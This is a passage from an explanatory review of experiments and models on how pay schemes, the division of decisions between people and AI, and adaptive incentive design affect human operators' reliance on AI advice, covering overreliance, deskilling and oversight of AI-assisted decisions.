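Performance pay made people work longer and follow good advice more closely, but it did not measurably improve their final estimates. The details of the experiment explain most of this apparent contradiction.

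Participants spent most of the extra time on their first estimate, where it was of little use. Among people who received ordinary algorithmic advice, performance pay added about 6.4 seconds to this estimate, which they made before seeing the advice, and less than one second to the final one. Their first estimates did not become noticeably more accurate, and even a clear improvement would have made little difference because the algorithm was so much better than the participants. Other things being equal, the true price was about 0.85 higher on average when the algorithm's estimate was higher by 1, but only 0.05 higher when a participant's own first estimate was higher by 1.

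Following the advice more closely should have made the final estimates slightly more accurate. Suppose a participant's first estimate is too high by 30 and the algorithm's is too high by 10. The final error is 20 with a weight of advice of 0.50 and 18.2 with a weight of 0.59. An improvement that small is easy to miss when participants differ widely in how accurately they estimate and how much they follow advice.

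Greiner and colleagues tested this explanation by recalculating the final estimates as if everyone in a group had used that group's average weight of advice. In this simulation, performance pay reduced the error by about 1.5, a statistically significant difference. The advice itself reduced errors by 18 to 25, depending on the stage of the experiment and how the researchers described the algorithm. An employer in this position would gain far more from providing the algorithm than from changing the pay.

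Tournament pay also made people work longer and rely more on the advice. In apartments 2–5 it reduced errors by about 10 among participants who had no advice, but had almost no effect among those with ordinary algorithmic advice. This suggests that the algorithm had already provided most of what extra effort could achieve. (An undated abstract by the same researchers, *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, reported that incentives improved performance with and without advice. The abstract of the 2024 working paper mentions only more effort and more reliance.)

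The experiment does not show why pay moved people towards the algorithm in Vienna and away from the formula in 1986. One difference is that participants in Vienna could move part of the way towards the advice, while those in 1986 made yes-or-no predictions and could only agree or disagree with the formula. People may also trust themselves more to spot an honours student than to guess the price of a stranger's flat.

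Overconfidence may also weaken the effect of pay. Performance pay raised the weight of advice by 0.15 among participants who did not overestimate their own performance and by 0.08 among those who did. This is what we would expect if overconfident people put their extra effort into their own judgement, but the difference could be due to chance.

Describing the algorithm differently achieved part of what performance pay did, at no cost. Some participants read that the algorithm also incorporated advice from five experts on Vienna's housing market. Under fixed pay, this raised the weight of advice by 0.09 for the first apartment and by 0.05 for the last five. Performance pay added less when participants had read this description, about 0.05 for the last five, so the two measures partly substituted for each other.

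### A bonus for working without the AI

Rewarding accuracy is not the only option. A principal can also pay operators for working a case out themselves. Holstein and colleagues proposed such a bonus to offset the effort that leads operators in their model to accept a less accurate AI. With a bonus θ for each correct answer that the operator reaches alone, the operator accepts the AI's answer only if

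P_AI ≥ P_H + (θP_H − λ)/(γ + β)

As before, P_AI and P_H are the probabilities that the AI and the operator are right, λ is the effort of solving, γ is the reward and β is the penalty. The operator receives the bonus θ only when right, so it is worth θP_H on average. If the principal sets θ = λ/P_H, the bonus offsets the effort, and the operator accepts the AI's answer whenever the AI is at least as accurate as the operator.

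In the earlier example, the reward and penalty were both 1, solving took effort worth 0.2, and the operator was right 85% of the time. The correct bonus is 0.2/0.85, or about 0.24. A bonus of 0.5 would raise the threshold for accepting to 0.85 + (0.425 − 0.2)/2 = 0.96, so the operator would reject an AI that is right 95% of the time. A bonus that is too large therefore replaces overreliance with underreliance. To set the bonus correctly, the principal must know how hard each case is and how good the operator is at it, and be able to tell independent work from copying.

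Holstein and colleagues tested the idea on 180 people from an online research platform, 60 under each pay scheme. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. For each image, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose to accept the answer or classify the image themselves. If they chose to classify it, the AI's answer disappeared and they picked from a grid of all the categories.

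One group earned 6p for every correct answer. A second earned 3p, plus a flat bonus of 3p if they had chosen to solve the image. A third earned 3p, plus a bonus of 6p for solving images on which the AI's confidence was below 50%. The most anyone could earn from these payments was £1.80 in every group.

| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images answered | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
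| Share of answers that were correct | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Share of AI answers accepted outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

The flat bonus seems to have been much too high. Holstein and colleagues set it so that always accepting and always solving would pay the same, assuming that solving an image takes 20 seconds. But participants with the flat bonus chose to solve most of their images and still answered 27 in five minutes, or one every 11 seconds. At that speed, someone who solves 27 images and gets half right earns about 81p, while someone who accepts the AI's answer on all 30 and gets half right earns 45p.

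A participant could expect to earn even more, 90p, by always clicking "solve" and then entering the AI's answer from memory. This was twice as much as for accepting the same answers openly. Some participants explained that they had chosen to solve images for the bonus even when they agreed with the AI. The rules allowed this, because the bonus did not depend on whether the final answer matched the AI's.

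However, the figures in the last row of the table overstate the gaming. In the group without a bonus, 17% of answers fitted the description, although nobody had a financial reason to copy. People who honestly solve an image will often agree with the AI, and they will agree more often as they solve more images. The rise from 17% to 45% therefore includes both copying for money and honest agreement, and the experiment can't separate them. A bonus for sentinel tasks would not have this weakness, because copying the AI's answer on those tasks earns nothing.

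### Small differences with large test statistics

The differences in accuracy are about one percentage point, or a quarter of an image per person. Holstein and colleagues nevertheless report them as highly significant, with t-values of −6.0 for the flat bonus and 5.0 for the targeted one. A t-value compares the size of a difference with what chance would produce, and values beyond about 2 in either direction usually count as significant.

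These t-values are hard to reconcile with the size of the experiment. For two groups of n people each, t is roughly d√(n/2), where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The flat bonus changed accuracy by 0.10 standard deviations, so with 60 people in each group t should be about 0.10 × √30 = 0.55. With an effect of that size, a t of 6 would normally require about 7,200 people per group.

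The likely cause is the way the analysis weighted participants. Each person's weight was roughly n/(p(1 − p)), where n is now the number of images they answered and p their score. Someone who got 64% of 25 images right would have a weight of about 109, and 60 such people would have a total weight of about 6,500. The reported t-values would make sense if the calculation treated that total as the number of participants. If so, both differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

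The weights also affect the averages. People who accept nearly all or nearly none of the AI's answers count most, because p(1 − p) is smallest for them, where p is the share of AI answers a person accepts. As a result, the flat-bonus group's overall acceptance rate is 13.0%, which is lower than its rate on any of the three kinds of image in the experiment.

| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
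|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted: AI and people equally good | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% |
| Accepted: AI better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Accepted: people better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Correct: AI and people equally good | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| Correct: AI better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Correct: people better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

Each kind made up a third of the images, so a simple average across them is a reasonable check. It gives acceptance rates of 48%, 21% and 33%, and accuracy of 64.2%, 64.1% and 68.1%. On these figures, the flat bonus left accuracy almost unchanged and the targeted bonus raised it by about four points, which would be a borderline result with 60 people per group.

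Reliance on the AI fell clearly under both bonuses, with or without special weighting. The drop was 1.59 standard deviations for the flat bonus and 1.34 for the targeted one, which would give unweighted t-values of about 8.7 and 7.3. The targeted bonus also reduced reliance where it was meant to, as people in that group accepted 10% of the AI's answers when a bonus was available and 45% when it was not.

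The most encouraging figure is the improvement from 49.9% to 57.3% on images where people were better than the AI, since operators are most useful in these cases. But the difference is only 0.25 standard deviations, too small to establish with groups of this size. Participants with the targeted bonus also reported a heavier mental workload and answered fewer images. Multiplying the averages in the first table gives about 15.4 correct answers per person with the targeted bonus, 16.3 with no bonus and 17.0 with the flat bonus. An employer with a queue of cases might therefore prefer the flat bonus, even though it was the bonus with the lowest accuracy.

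### How experiments usually pay

Experiments that vary pay are rare in research on AI advice. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies, published up to late 2023, in which online workers made decisions with the help of an AI. Only 52 mentioned any bonus. Researchers mostly chose the amounts by rule of thumb without explaining them, and only 12 papers discussed how the incentives might have affected the results.

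A participant who receives $2.50 whatever they answer has no financial reason to check the AI, so a study of overreliance that uses flat pay partly measures what people do when accuracy earns them nothing. Bonuses can also fail to reward checking. One study in the review paid $5 to anyone whose accuracy was above 65%. If an AI is right 75% of the time, a participant can expect to earn such a bonus by accepting all its answers.

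The few studies that varied the stakes had mixed results. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Overreliance depended on the money at stake, the difficulty of the maze and the difficulty of the AI's explanations, which fits the view that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. But Kaur and colleagues quote a study in which the amount at stake had no effect on people's trust in a model, within the limited range it tested. Trust is an attitude, though, and people can check an AI more carefully for a larger reward without trusting it any less.

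### From online tasks to professional work

Pay most clearly affected what participants could simply decide to do, such as spending longer on an apartment, accepting fewer answers or clicking "solve" to collect a bonus. Accuracy depends on those choices and on whether the person knows anything that the AI does not. Students guessing Airbnb prices mostly had no such knowledge, and they could not gain it by spending more time.

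Professionals may respond better because they more often have such knowledge, as Kesavan's spare-parts merchants probably did for high-margin products. Pay can also lead people to acquire skills, but a ten-minute experiment can't show this effect. Camerer and Hogarth note that people build expertise over years and that incentives surely influence whether they do.

Other differences between the experiments and real jobs seem to make the results too optimistic about performance pay. In Vienna, most of the extra time people spent under performance pay had disappeared by the sixth apartment, although practice may explain some of that decline. Holstein's participants found the easiest way to earn a bonus in only five minutes, and a claims reviewer would have months to look for one.

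The small sums in these experiments are less of a problem than they seem. Holstein's participants earned an average of only 81p on top of a £1 fee, but in Camerer and Hogarth's review, introducing a small reward changed behaviour more often than multiplying an existing one. Online tasks leave out everything else an operator stands to gain or lose, such as a promotion, a lawsuit or the goodwill of a supplier.

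The AI systems in these experiments also made frequent mistakes. The one that Holstein's participants used was wrong on about half of the chosen images, so anyone who checked it soon found errors. The theory predicts the most trouble when an AI errs once in a hundred or a thousand cases, and testing that would require many more cases per person. Researchers could randomly assign professional reviewers to different pay schemes for several months, plant the same small number of errors in everyone's work, and measure how many each group catches.

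## Can the division of decisions between person and machine reduce the need for incentives?

Paying operators to check a very accurate AI is expensive, and experiments with pay have found only small gains in accuracy. A principal can instead change the job by choosing which cases reach an operator, who has the final say, and how much of the AI's output the operator sees. Each choice changes what the operator gains from working carefully, so it acts as an incentive even if pay stays the same.

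### Who has the final say

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a principal who gives the final say either to an operator or to an AI. Suppose a firm is filling a post. Its favourite candidate is worth B to the firm, and the hiring manager's favourite is worth αB to it, where α is between 0 and 1. The manager values their own favourite at b and the firm's favourite at βb. Choosing without knowing which candidate is which would be worse than hiring nobody. With effort e, the manager identifies both favourites with probability e. The AI identifies the firm's favourite with probability E.

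A manager with the final say hires their own favourite if they have done the work, and otherwise accepts the AI's candidate, if it has found one. The firm's average payoff is then eαB + (1 − e)EB. If the AI has the final say, the manager's work matters only when the AI finds nobody, and the firm's average payoff is EB + (1 − E)eαB.

The manager therefore works less when the AI decides. If effort reduces the manager's payoff by e²/2 and b is 1, the manager chooses e = 1 − βE when deciding and e = 1 − E when the AI decides. A better AI reduces effort in both cases. The table shows the results for α = 0.8, β = 0.5 and B = 100.

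| How often the AI finds the firm's favourite | Effort if the manager decides | Firm's payoff | Effort if the AI decides | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.00 | 80.0 | – | – |
| 50% | 0.75 | 72.5 | 0.50 | 70.0 |
| 70% | 0.65 | 76.5 | 0.30 | 77.2 |
| 90% | 0.55 | 84.5 | 0.10 | 90.8 |

An AI that succeeds 50% or 70% of the time leaves the firm worse off than having no AI, whether the person or the AI decides. If the AI succeeds 90% of the time, the firm should let it decide.

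These losses depend on the manager being someone who would have done all the work without an AI, so a mediocre AI does harm mainly when it displaces a diligent person. If b were 0.5, the manager would find a candidate only half the time without an AI, and the firm's payoff would be 40. Adding the 50% AI as an adviser would raise the payoff to about 61.

Athey and colleagues prove that the principal always prefers a more accurate AI if the operator's interests differ enough from its own, or if effort responds little to the AI's quality. Otherwise it may prefer a worse one, even when the two agree completely about which choice is best. They describe four types of AI on this basis:

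- A replacement AI has the final say, and the principal wants it to be as accurate as possible.
- An unreliable AI also has the final say, but the principal keeps it less accurate than it could be so that people still work on the cases it can't settle.
- An augmentation AI advises an operator whose effort hardly depends on it, so every improvement helps.
- An antagonistic AI advises an operator who would otherwise lean on it. The principal biases it towards choices the operator dislikes, which gives the operator a reason to do the work.

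The last type can backfire. In an example from Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020), managers who prefer to hire people like themselves are given an unbiased AI. They may respond by reading every application, but only to build a case for the candidate they already wanted. Letting the AI overrule them would remove the bias, but it would also remove their reason to read the applications.

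The model is not based on data and leaves out pay, but it identifies two things a principal would need to know before buying a better system: how hard the operators work now and how much of that work they would stop doing.

### Advice on what the operator doesn't know

A principal that leaves the final say with operators can still choose what advice they receive. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) argue that when a person decides, a system should be designed to improve that person's decisions, whereas developers usually train it to recommend the decision most likely to be right. A recommendation has an effect only if it changes the operator's decision, so its value depends on whether the decisions it changes get better. The designer can also withhold recommendations in some cases. McLaughlin and Spiess's earlier work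 on the extra blame for mistakes made against advice gives one reason to do so, since an operator who knows better can then act on that knowledge without risking the extra blame.

In a test of the idea, 1,083 people each made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions for a chance of a $2 bonus. Participants knew which role an applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. All the engineering applicants were good hires, compared with 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants. Someone who made the best use of either piece of information alone would have been right 76% of the time.

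| Algorithm | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Predictive: recommends the likeliest answer for each personality type | 76.2% |
| Triage: as predictive, but silent on two of the five types | 78.8% |
| Complementary: recommends the likeliest answer among non-engineers | 81.6% |
| Complementary triage: as complementary, but silent on two types | 80.1% |

The complementary algorithm differed from the predictive one for only one personality type. It recommended rejecting everyone of that type, including engineers, because most of the non-engineers were bad hires. If participants had always followed it, they could not have done better than with the predictive algorithm. But they knew that every engineer was a good hire and often overrode the algorithm for engineers, so it helped them with the candidates they were unsure about.

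Withholding advice improved on the predictive algorithm but added nothing to the complementary one. Most of the gain came from aiming the advice at what the operators didn't know. That was easy in this experiment, because the researchers knew exactly what information participants had and told participants the algorithm's rule. An employer would have to infer its operators' private information from their past decisions.

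Withholding an AI's estimate can also mislead people. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute breathing failure, based on written cases. An AI estimated the chance of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. For the conditions the AI got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without the AI and 50% when they saw its estimates. Another group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong estimates.

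Hiding the estimates restored part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then left significantly more patients who needed treatment untreated than they did without AI. They seem to have taken a missing estimate as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although all of them had confirmed that an estimate could be missing whether or not the AI had predicted the condition. The effect was strongest among clinicians who had never used AI in their practice. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which estimates to hide. A real system would have to predict which of its estimates were wrong, so it would probably do worse.

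### Why an adviser with other goals conveys less

If operators want something different from the principal, the principal might use the advice to steer them. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) shows that this works on an operator who reacts to advice in a fixed way. For example, a loan officer might treat an 80% chance of repayment as if it were 67%. An algorithm that has learned this habit can report 94%, and the officer will act as if the chance were 80%.

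An officer who realizes what the algorithm is doing will correct for it. Xu and Dean prove that the algorithm can then convey only coarse information, such as a range containing the true value, and that it conveys nothing if the two sides' goals differ enough.

Their model uses a continuous scale, but a choice between approving and refusing a loan shows the logic. Suppose a third of applicants have a 90% chance of repaying, a third have a 60% chance and a third have a 20% chance. The bank wants to approve only applicants with a chance above 70%. The officer, who likes to help customers, would approve anyone above 50%.

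With honest estimates, the officer would approve the middle group, which the bank doesn't want. So the bank's software gives coarser advice, labeling the first group "strong" and the other two "weak". The officer knows how the labels work, but can't tell the two weak groups apart. Their average chance of repaying is 40%, so the officer refuses them all, as the bank wants.

Now suppose the officer would approve anyone above 30%. An average of 40% is above that threshold, so the officer approves the weak applicants along with the strong ones, and the labels no longer affect any decision. Even this officer would refuse an applicant with a 20% chance of repaying if they could identify one. But the bank would also want to use any label that led to a refusal on the middle group, so the officer can't trust the label to identify only the worst applicants. Both sides would do better if the bank could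 prove its estimates were honest, for instance by letting officers check past estimates against repayments.

In this model the operator has no private information about the case. If an officer had learned that an applicant was about to lose their job, software that successfully steered the officer would prevent that knowledge from affecting the decision. Xu and Dean also warn of "accountability laundering", in which the designer controls the outcome while the officer remains answerable for it.

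### Measuring which cases need a person

A principal deciding how to divide cases must choose among a huge number of possible designs, and operators may respond to each one differently. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) reduces the problem to one curve, V(x), which is the probability that an operator decides a case correctly after learning that the AI puts the chance of "true" at x.

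The AI's estimates must be calibrated, so that statements it rates at 80% are true 80% of the time. Acting on an estimate x without a person is then right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The principal should automate the cases where that probability is above V(x), the operators' accuracy given that estimate, and give the rest to people. Because V is based on what operators actually do, the principal needn't know whether their mistakes come from low effort, distrust or poor reasoning. The method assumes that operators' accuracy depends only on x, whatever the policy that produced it.

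An experiment in July 2024 estimated the curve with 1,501 Americans, who each judged 30 factual statements with the help of estimates from GPT-4o, then a leading model. Participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance of winning $20, which rose with their accuracy. When the AI put the chance that a statement was true at 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, so their judgment added a good deal. When its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they were right less often than if they had followed it.

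In September 2024, the researchers tested five policies on new participants. The times in the table are averages over all statements, counting automated ones as zero.

| Policy | Correct | Seconds of human work per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide without the AI | 68.9% | 48.3 |
| People decide, seeing the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 44.6 |
| People decide, seeing one of three levels | 72.5% | 44.6 |
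| AI decides everything (calculated) | 73.3% | 0 |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without it | 74.7% | 16.0 |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% | 20.0 |

The last policy was the best, as expected from the curve, but its lead over the one above it could easily be due to chance. Almost all the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and the machine, and very little from helping people with their share. Where the law requires a person to decide every case, showing that person the estimate helps, and a three-level signal works as well as an exact figure.

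Seeing the AI's estimates reduced participants' effort. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it put the chance at 50%, though part of that gap is probably because such statements are also easier for people. Overall, participants who saw the estimates spent about 8% less time than those who didn't. The quality of people's own judgement hardly changed. It fell noticeably only for statements the AI considered probably false, where their chance of being right based on their own information dropped by 2.7 percentage points.

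Participants were overconfident. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting people to give the AI's estimates their proper weight would add only 0.1. Automation helped mainly because it stopped people from overruling the AI when they were wrongly sure of themselves, and it is not clear that higher pay would have reduced their overconfidence. The participants were amateurs, however. In the same researchers' earlier work, radiologists judged their own ability well but gave the AI too little weight.

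Dividing the cases also eases the contracting paradox by making accuracy-based pay cheaper. If operators see only cases where the AI is wrong 40% of the time, the model in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* gives a reward per correct answer of 0.8/0.4 = 2, compared with 0.8/0.01 = 80 when the AI is wrong 1% of the time.

Dividing decisions between people and AI adds less accuracy as the AI improves. Using the curve from 2024, Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best policy for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. The model alone is right 86.4% of the time. The best policy would give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Letting people decide everything with the model's help would lower accuracy to 83.0%. These projections assume that people respond to the new model's estimates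 exactly as they did to the old one's, which nobody has tested.

### Using a worse AI to keep people alert

Athey's model suggests the more drastic approach of choosing an AI that errs often enough to keep its operators attentive. Dell'Acqua's study offers some support, because its recruiters spent more time on each résumé when their AI was less accurate. A weaker system may also cost less, and frequent errors give operators practice in finding them.

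The objection is that the principal accepts avoidable errors in exchange for attention that may not catch them. Suppose a hospital could use an AI that errs in 2% of cases but chooses one that errs in 10%. Its doctors must catch 80% of the errors to match the better system with nobody checking it. If they would have caught a third of the better system's errors, they must catch 87% of the worse system's to do as well. The checking also takes up their time, and a patient harmed by a remaining error could fairly ask why the hospital had not used the better system.

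Evidence that people catch that many errors is hard to find. The clinicians in Jabbour's study did worse when shown a wrong estimate than when shown none, so seeing errors did not make them careful enough to compensate.

The curve that Agarwal and colleagues measured can be used to test more generally whether a less accurate AI would help. Such an AI produces estimates closer to the average. In the 2024 figures, people who are told that a statement has a 24%, 57% or 81% chance of being true judge it correctly about 73%, 64% and 79% of the time. If they are told only that 65% of all statements are true, they are right 67% of the time, which is worse than the average across the three levels. A weaker AI would help only if the curve bulged upwards somewhere, so that people did better with a vague estimate than with a sharp one. There was no sign of such a bulge in the data, although one could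 appear in a task where people's effort responded more strongly to the AI.

An AI's errors are easier to catch when people know where to expect them. If pharmacists know that a system ignores allergies, they can check allergies and little else. Similarly, the complementary algorithm in the hiring experiment gave bad advice about engineers, and participants could see at once which applicants were engineers.

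In theory, an AI can also help its user when its mistakes differ from hers. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver who picks the best of three routes 90% of the time and otherwise picks the second best. If an app suggests only the best and the worst route, she always chooses correctly, because the app's bad suggestion replaces the route she might have picked by mistake. But the driver in this model doesn't decide how hard to think, so the result shows how her mistakes combine with the app's, not how the app affects her attention.

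A principal can usually keep operators attentive in less harmful ways than deliberately weakening the system. Sentinel tasks give operators errors to find without lowering the quality of real outputs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends shifts, so that operators can rest, and "strategic friction", meaning interface steps that keep people engaged with what they are approving. A weaker system makes more sense for drafts, where errors do no harm until someone signs the document, than for decisions that take effect immediately.

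### What happens when people see only the hard cases

Dividing cases by the AI's confidence has drawbacks that a short experiment can't show. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation": automation leaves people the hardest tasks, and without practice they lose the skills those tasks require. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes her argument, and *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) raises the same concern about software engineers who handle only the cases that AI tools escalate to them.

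Handling only hard cases also makes a person's accuracy record look worse. Participants in the fact-checking experiment were right 62% of the time on the statements that were hardest for the AI. An employer that compared this with the AI's record on easy statements might conclude that its staff were careless, and staff who expected that comparison would have reason to avoid difficult work.

The best direct evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. In procedures without AI, the share of patients in whom they found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% in the three months before their clinics introduced AI to 22.4% in the three months after. The comparison was not randomized, so changes in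 the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Less experienced doctors found more while using the AI, but after it was removed they showed no clear gain or loss from where they started, once the results were adjusted for differences between patients.

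The Norwegian study followed each doctor for longer, but it also had no control group, and some of the less experienced doctors did few procedures in the last phase. Neither study tested full automation, because the doctors still performed every examination themselves. Someone whose easy cases go straight to a machine gets no practice on them.

Two theoretical papers try to calculate how much practice people need. In *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), workers lose skill when the AI does the job and learn most when it is moderately reliable, because they then see both useful output and failures. *The Institutional Window* (2026) derives the share of cases that people must work on themselves to keep their skill constant:

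h = γ/(φp + γ)

Here p is the AI's error rate, φ is the speed of learning from its failures, and γ is the speed of forgetting. If learning is five times as fast as forgetting, people must work on 67% of cases when the AI errs in 10% of them, and on 95% when it errs in 1%. For radiology, the paper estimates that the share is above 90%, which would cancel most of the savings from automation.

That conclusion rests on the assumption that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. The paper also considers a version in which people build some skill by actively checking correct outputs. If checking a correct output teaches half as much as a failure, the required share at a 1% error rate falls from 95% to about 28%. Nobody has measured these learning rates well enough to say which figure is more accurate.

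Automation can also make it harder to notice when the software becomes less accurate. Suppose an insurer's software approves routine claims without human review, and a new kind of fraud makes its high-confidence estimates wrong. Staff see only the claims with low-confidence estimates, so they may never encounter the errors. Agarwal and colleagues note that a designer can recalibrate an AI when the data shift slowly, but this requires a sample of cases in which the truth is known.

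A principal can obtain that sample by sending people a random selection of the easy cases. If the software decides 10,000 claims a month, a 2% sample is 200 claims. With an error rate of 2%, the sample would contain about four errors. If the rate rose to 6%, it would contain about 12, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. If reviewers were as unreliable as the fact-checkers, their own mistakes would obscure this increase, so a second, more expert reviewer would have to settle each disagreement with the software.

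The reviewers should not see the AI's answer, so that they get real practice on ordinary cases. Paying for accuracy also works better here than it does for checking AI outputs, because reviewers can't get most answers right without effort by copying the AI.

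## How can incentives steer operators whose preferences are unknown?

A principal who sets a bonus needs to know how operators weigh money against effort. In the earlier example, a sentinel bonus of 16 led to an effort of 0.8, but it would lead to only 0.4 if the operator found checking twice as tiresome as the principal assumed. Control engineers, who design the systems that run power grids, traffic and buildings, face the same difficulty. People choose when to use electricity, which road to take or how warm to keep a room. Engineers can influence these choices but can't dictate them, and they don't know what people would want in return for changing them.

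Sometimes a well-chosen rule works whatever people prefer. Chremos and Malikopoulos (2022), in *Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering*, give the example of a parent dividing a cake between two children who may disagree about which slice is bigger. If one child cuts and the other chooses, the first has a reason to cut evenly, and the parent need not know how either child judges the slices. Few engineering problems have such a simple rule. An alternative is to learn people's preferences from how they respond to payments and adjust the payments along the way.

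### The leader-follower model

Engineers usually call the principal a planner. The planner announces a payment rule, and each person then chooses the action best for them. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move before followers respond and can choose that move by predicting their responses.

When there are several followers, one person's best action may depend on what the others do, as a driver's best route depends on traffic. The planner therefore looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that nobody could improve on by changing only their own. If x stands for everyone's actions, f_i(x) for person i's own costs and γ_i(x) for the charge they pay (negative if it is a reward), each person minimizes

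f_i(x) + γ_i(x)

The planner tries to choose the charges so that the resulting equilibrium matches the system-wide goal.

Suppose an AI system that runs a building's heating proposes 21 degrees for a room, and an operator who prefers 24 can override it. The operator's discomfort at a setting of x is worth (x − 24)²/3, so each further degree away from 24 is harder to bear than the last. With a charge of p per degree, the operator chooses

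x = 24 − 1.5p

The operator chooses a setting of 24 degrees with no charge and 22.5 degrees with a charge of 1. The planner doesn't know the formula for this operator's discomfort, but can see that the charge lowered the setting by 1.5 degrees. If discomfort is quadratic, a charge of 2 will lower it by 3 degrees, to the 21 degrees the system needs.

The planner can see the setting, so hidden effort isn't a problem in this example. The example also assumes that the planner knows 21 is the right setting. This is a strong assumption, because an operator may have a good reason to choose 24, such as a broken window or an ill patient in the room. A charge that brings the setting down to 21 would then stop this private information from affecting the decision. Similarly, insurers need case managers largely because they can't calculate the right length of every nursing-home stay. The method therefore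 suits decisions where the planner knows what the system needs and is unsure only about what people want.

### Learning preferences while setting payments

Ratliff and Fiez (2018), in *Adaptive Incentive Design*, turn this reasoning into an algorithm that repeats four steps:

1. The planner guesses each person's preferences. It assumes a formula for their costs and fills in the unknown numbers.
2. It sets payments that would make the desired actions an equilibrium if the guess were right.
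3. It observes what people do.
4. It updates the guess to fit their choices better, and returns to the second step.

The update relies on the fact that people stop adjusting a setting when the discomfort of a further change would equal the charge it saves. The operator in the example stops at 22.5 degrees, so lowering the setting slightly further must add discomfort at a rate of 1 per degree, the same as the charge. Suppose the planner had guessed that the discomfort was (x − 24)²/6. It would have set a charge of 1 and expected a setting of 21. At 22.5, its formula gives a rate of only 0.5 per degree, half the rate revealed by the operator's choice. Doubling the estimate gives the true formula and a charge of 2. The actual algorithm usually corrects only part of the error in each round, so it takes longer.

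Ratliff and Fiez prove that the planner's estimates approach people's true preferences under several conditions. The planner must know the general form of people's costs, such as a quadratic, and lack only the parameters. The payment rule must be flexible enough to make the desired outcome an equilibrium. People must either choose an equilibrium each time or adjust their actions by a simple rule that the planner knows.

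Operators' choices must also keep varying enough to be informative, a condition engineers call persistent excitation. If the planner knows neither the operator's preferred setting nor how strongly they care about it, a choice of 22.5 degrees under a charge of 1 could mean that the operator prefers 24 and moves 1.5 degrees for each unit of charge, or that they prefer 23 and move only half a degree. The charge needed to reach 21 is 2 in the first case and 4 in the second. The planner can find out which is right only by trying a different charge.

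Ratliff and Fiez tested the algorithm in simulations without human participants. In one, a regulator pushed two competing firms towards target prices of 5 and 7. The prices reached their targets almost immediately. The estimates of the firms' preferences took much longer to become accurate, partly because prices provide little information about preferences once they stop changing. The regulator also reached the targets when it assumed the wrong formula for the firms' behaviour. A planner may therefore be able to steer people without understanding them well, at least if they behave like the simulated firms.

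*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to systems where an action changes later conditions. For example, heating a room in the morning affects how much heat it needs in the afternoon. People plan their actions over a whole "season", and the planner then sees an imprecise record of what happened. Ordinary regression on this record would give biased estimates of people's preferences, so the algorithm subtracts the bias expected from measurement errors.

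The algorithm also adds small random changes to the payments to keep people's responses informative, so this doesn't have to be assumed. It shrinks these changes over time because each one moves people slightly away from the best outcome. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average loss compared with a planner who knew everyone's preferences falls to zero, as does the average net amount the planner collects or pays out.

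The guaranteed rate of learning can be slow. If the random changes shrink at the best rate, the bound on the average loss falls roughly in proportion to H^(−1/(2n+1)), where H is the number of seasons and n is the number of quantities that describe the system's state, such as room temperatures. Halving the bound takes about eight times as many seasons if n is 1, and 128 times as many if n is 3. Real systems might learn faster than the bound suggests, but Zhang and colleagues tested their method only in a simulation of countries that share pollution.

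### Why operators may hide their preferences

An operator who realizes that today's response determines tomorrow's payment has a reason to change that response. Suppose the planner pays a reward for each degree below 24 instead of charging for heat. At a reward of 1 per degree, an honest operator lowers the temperature to 22.5, and the planner then offers 2 per degree to bring it down to 21. From then on, the operator receives 6 each season and bears discomfort worth 3, for a net gain of 3.

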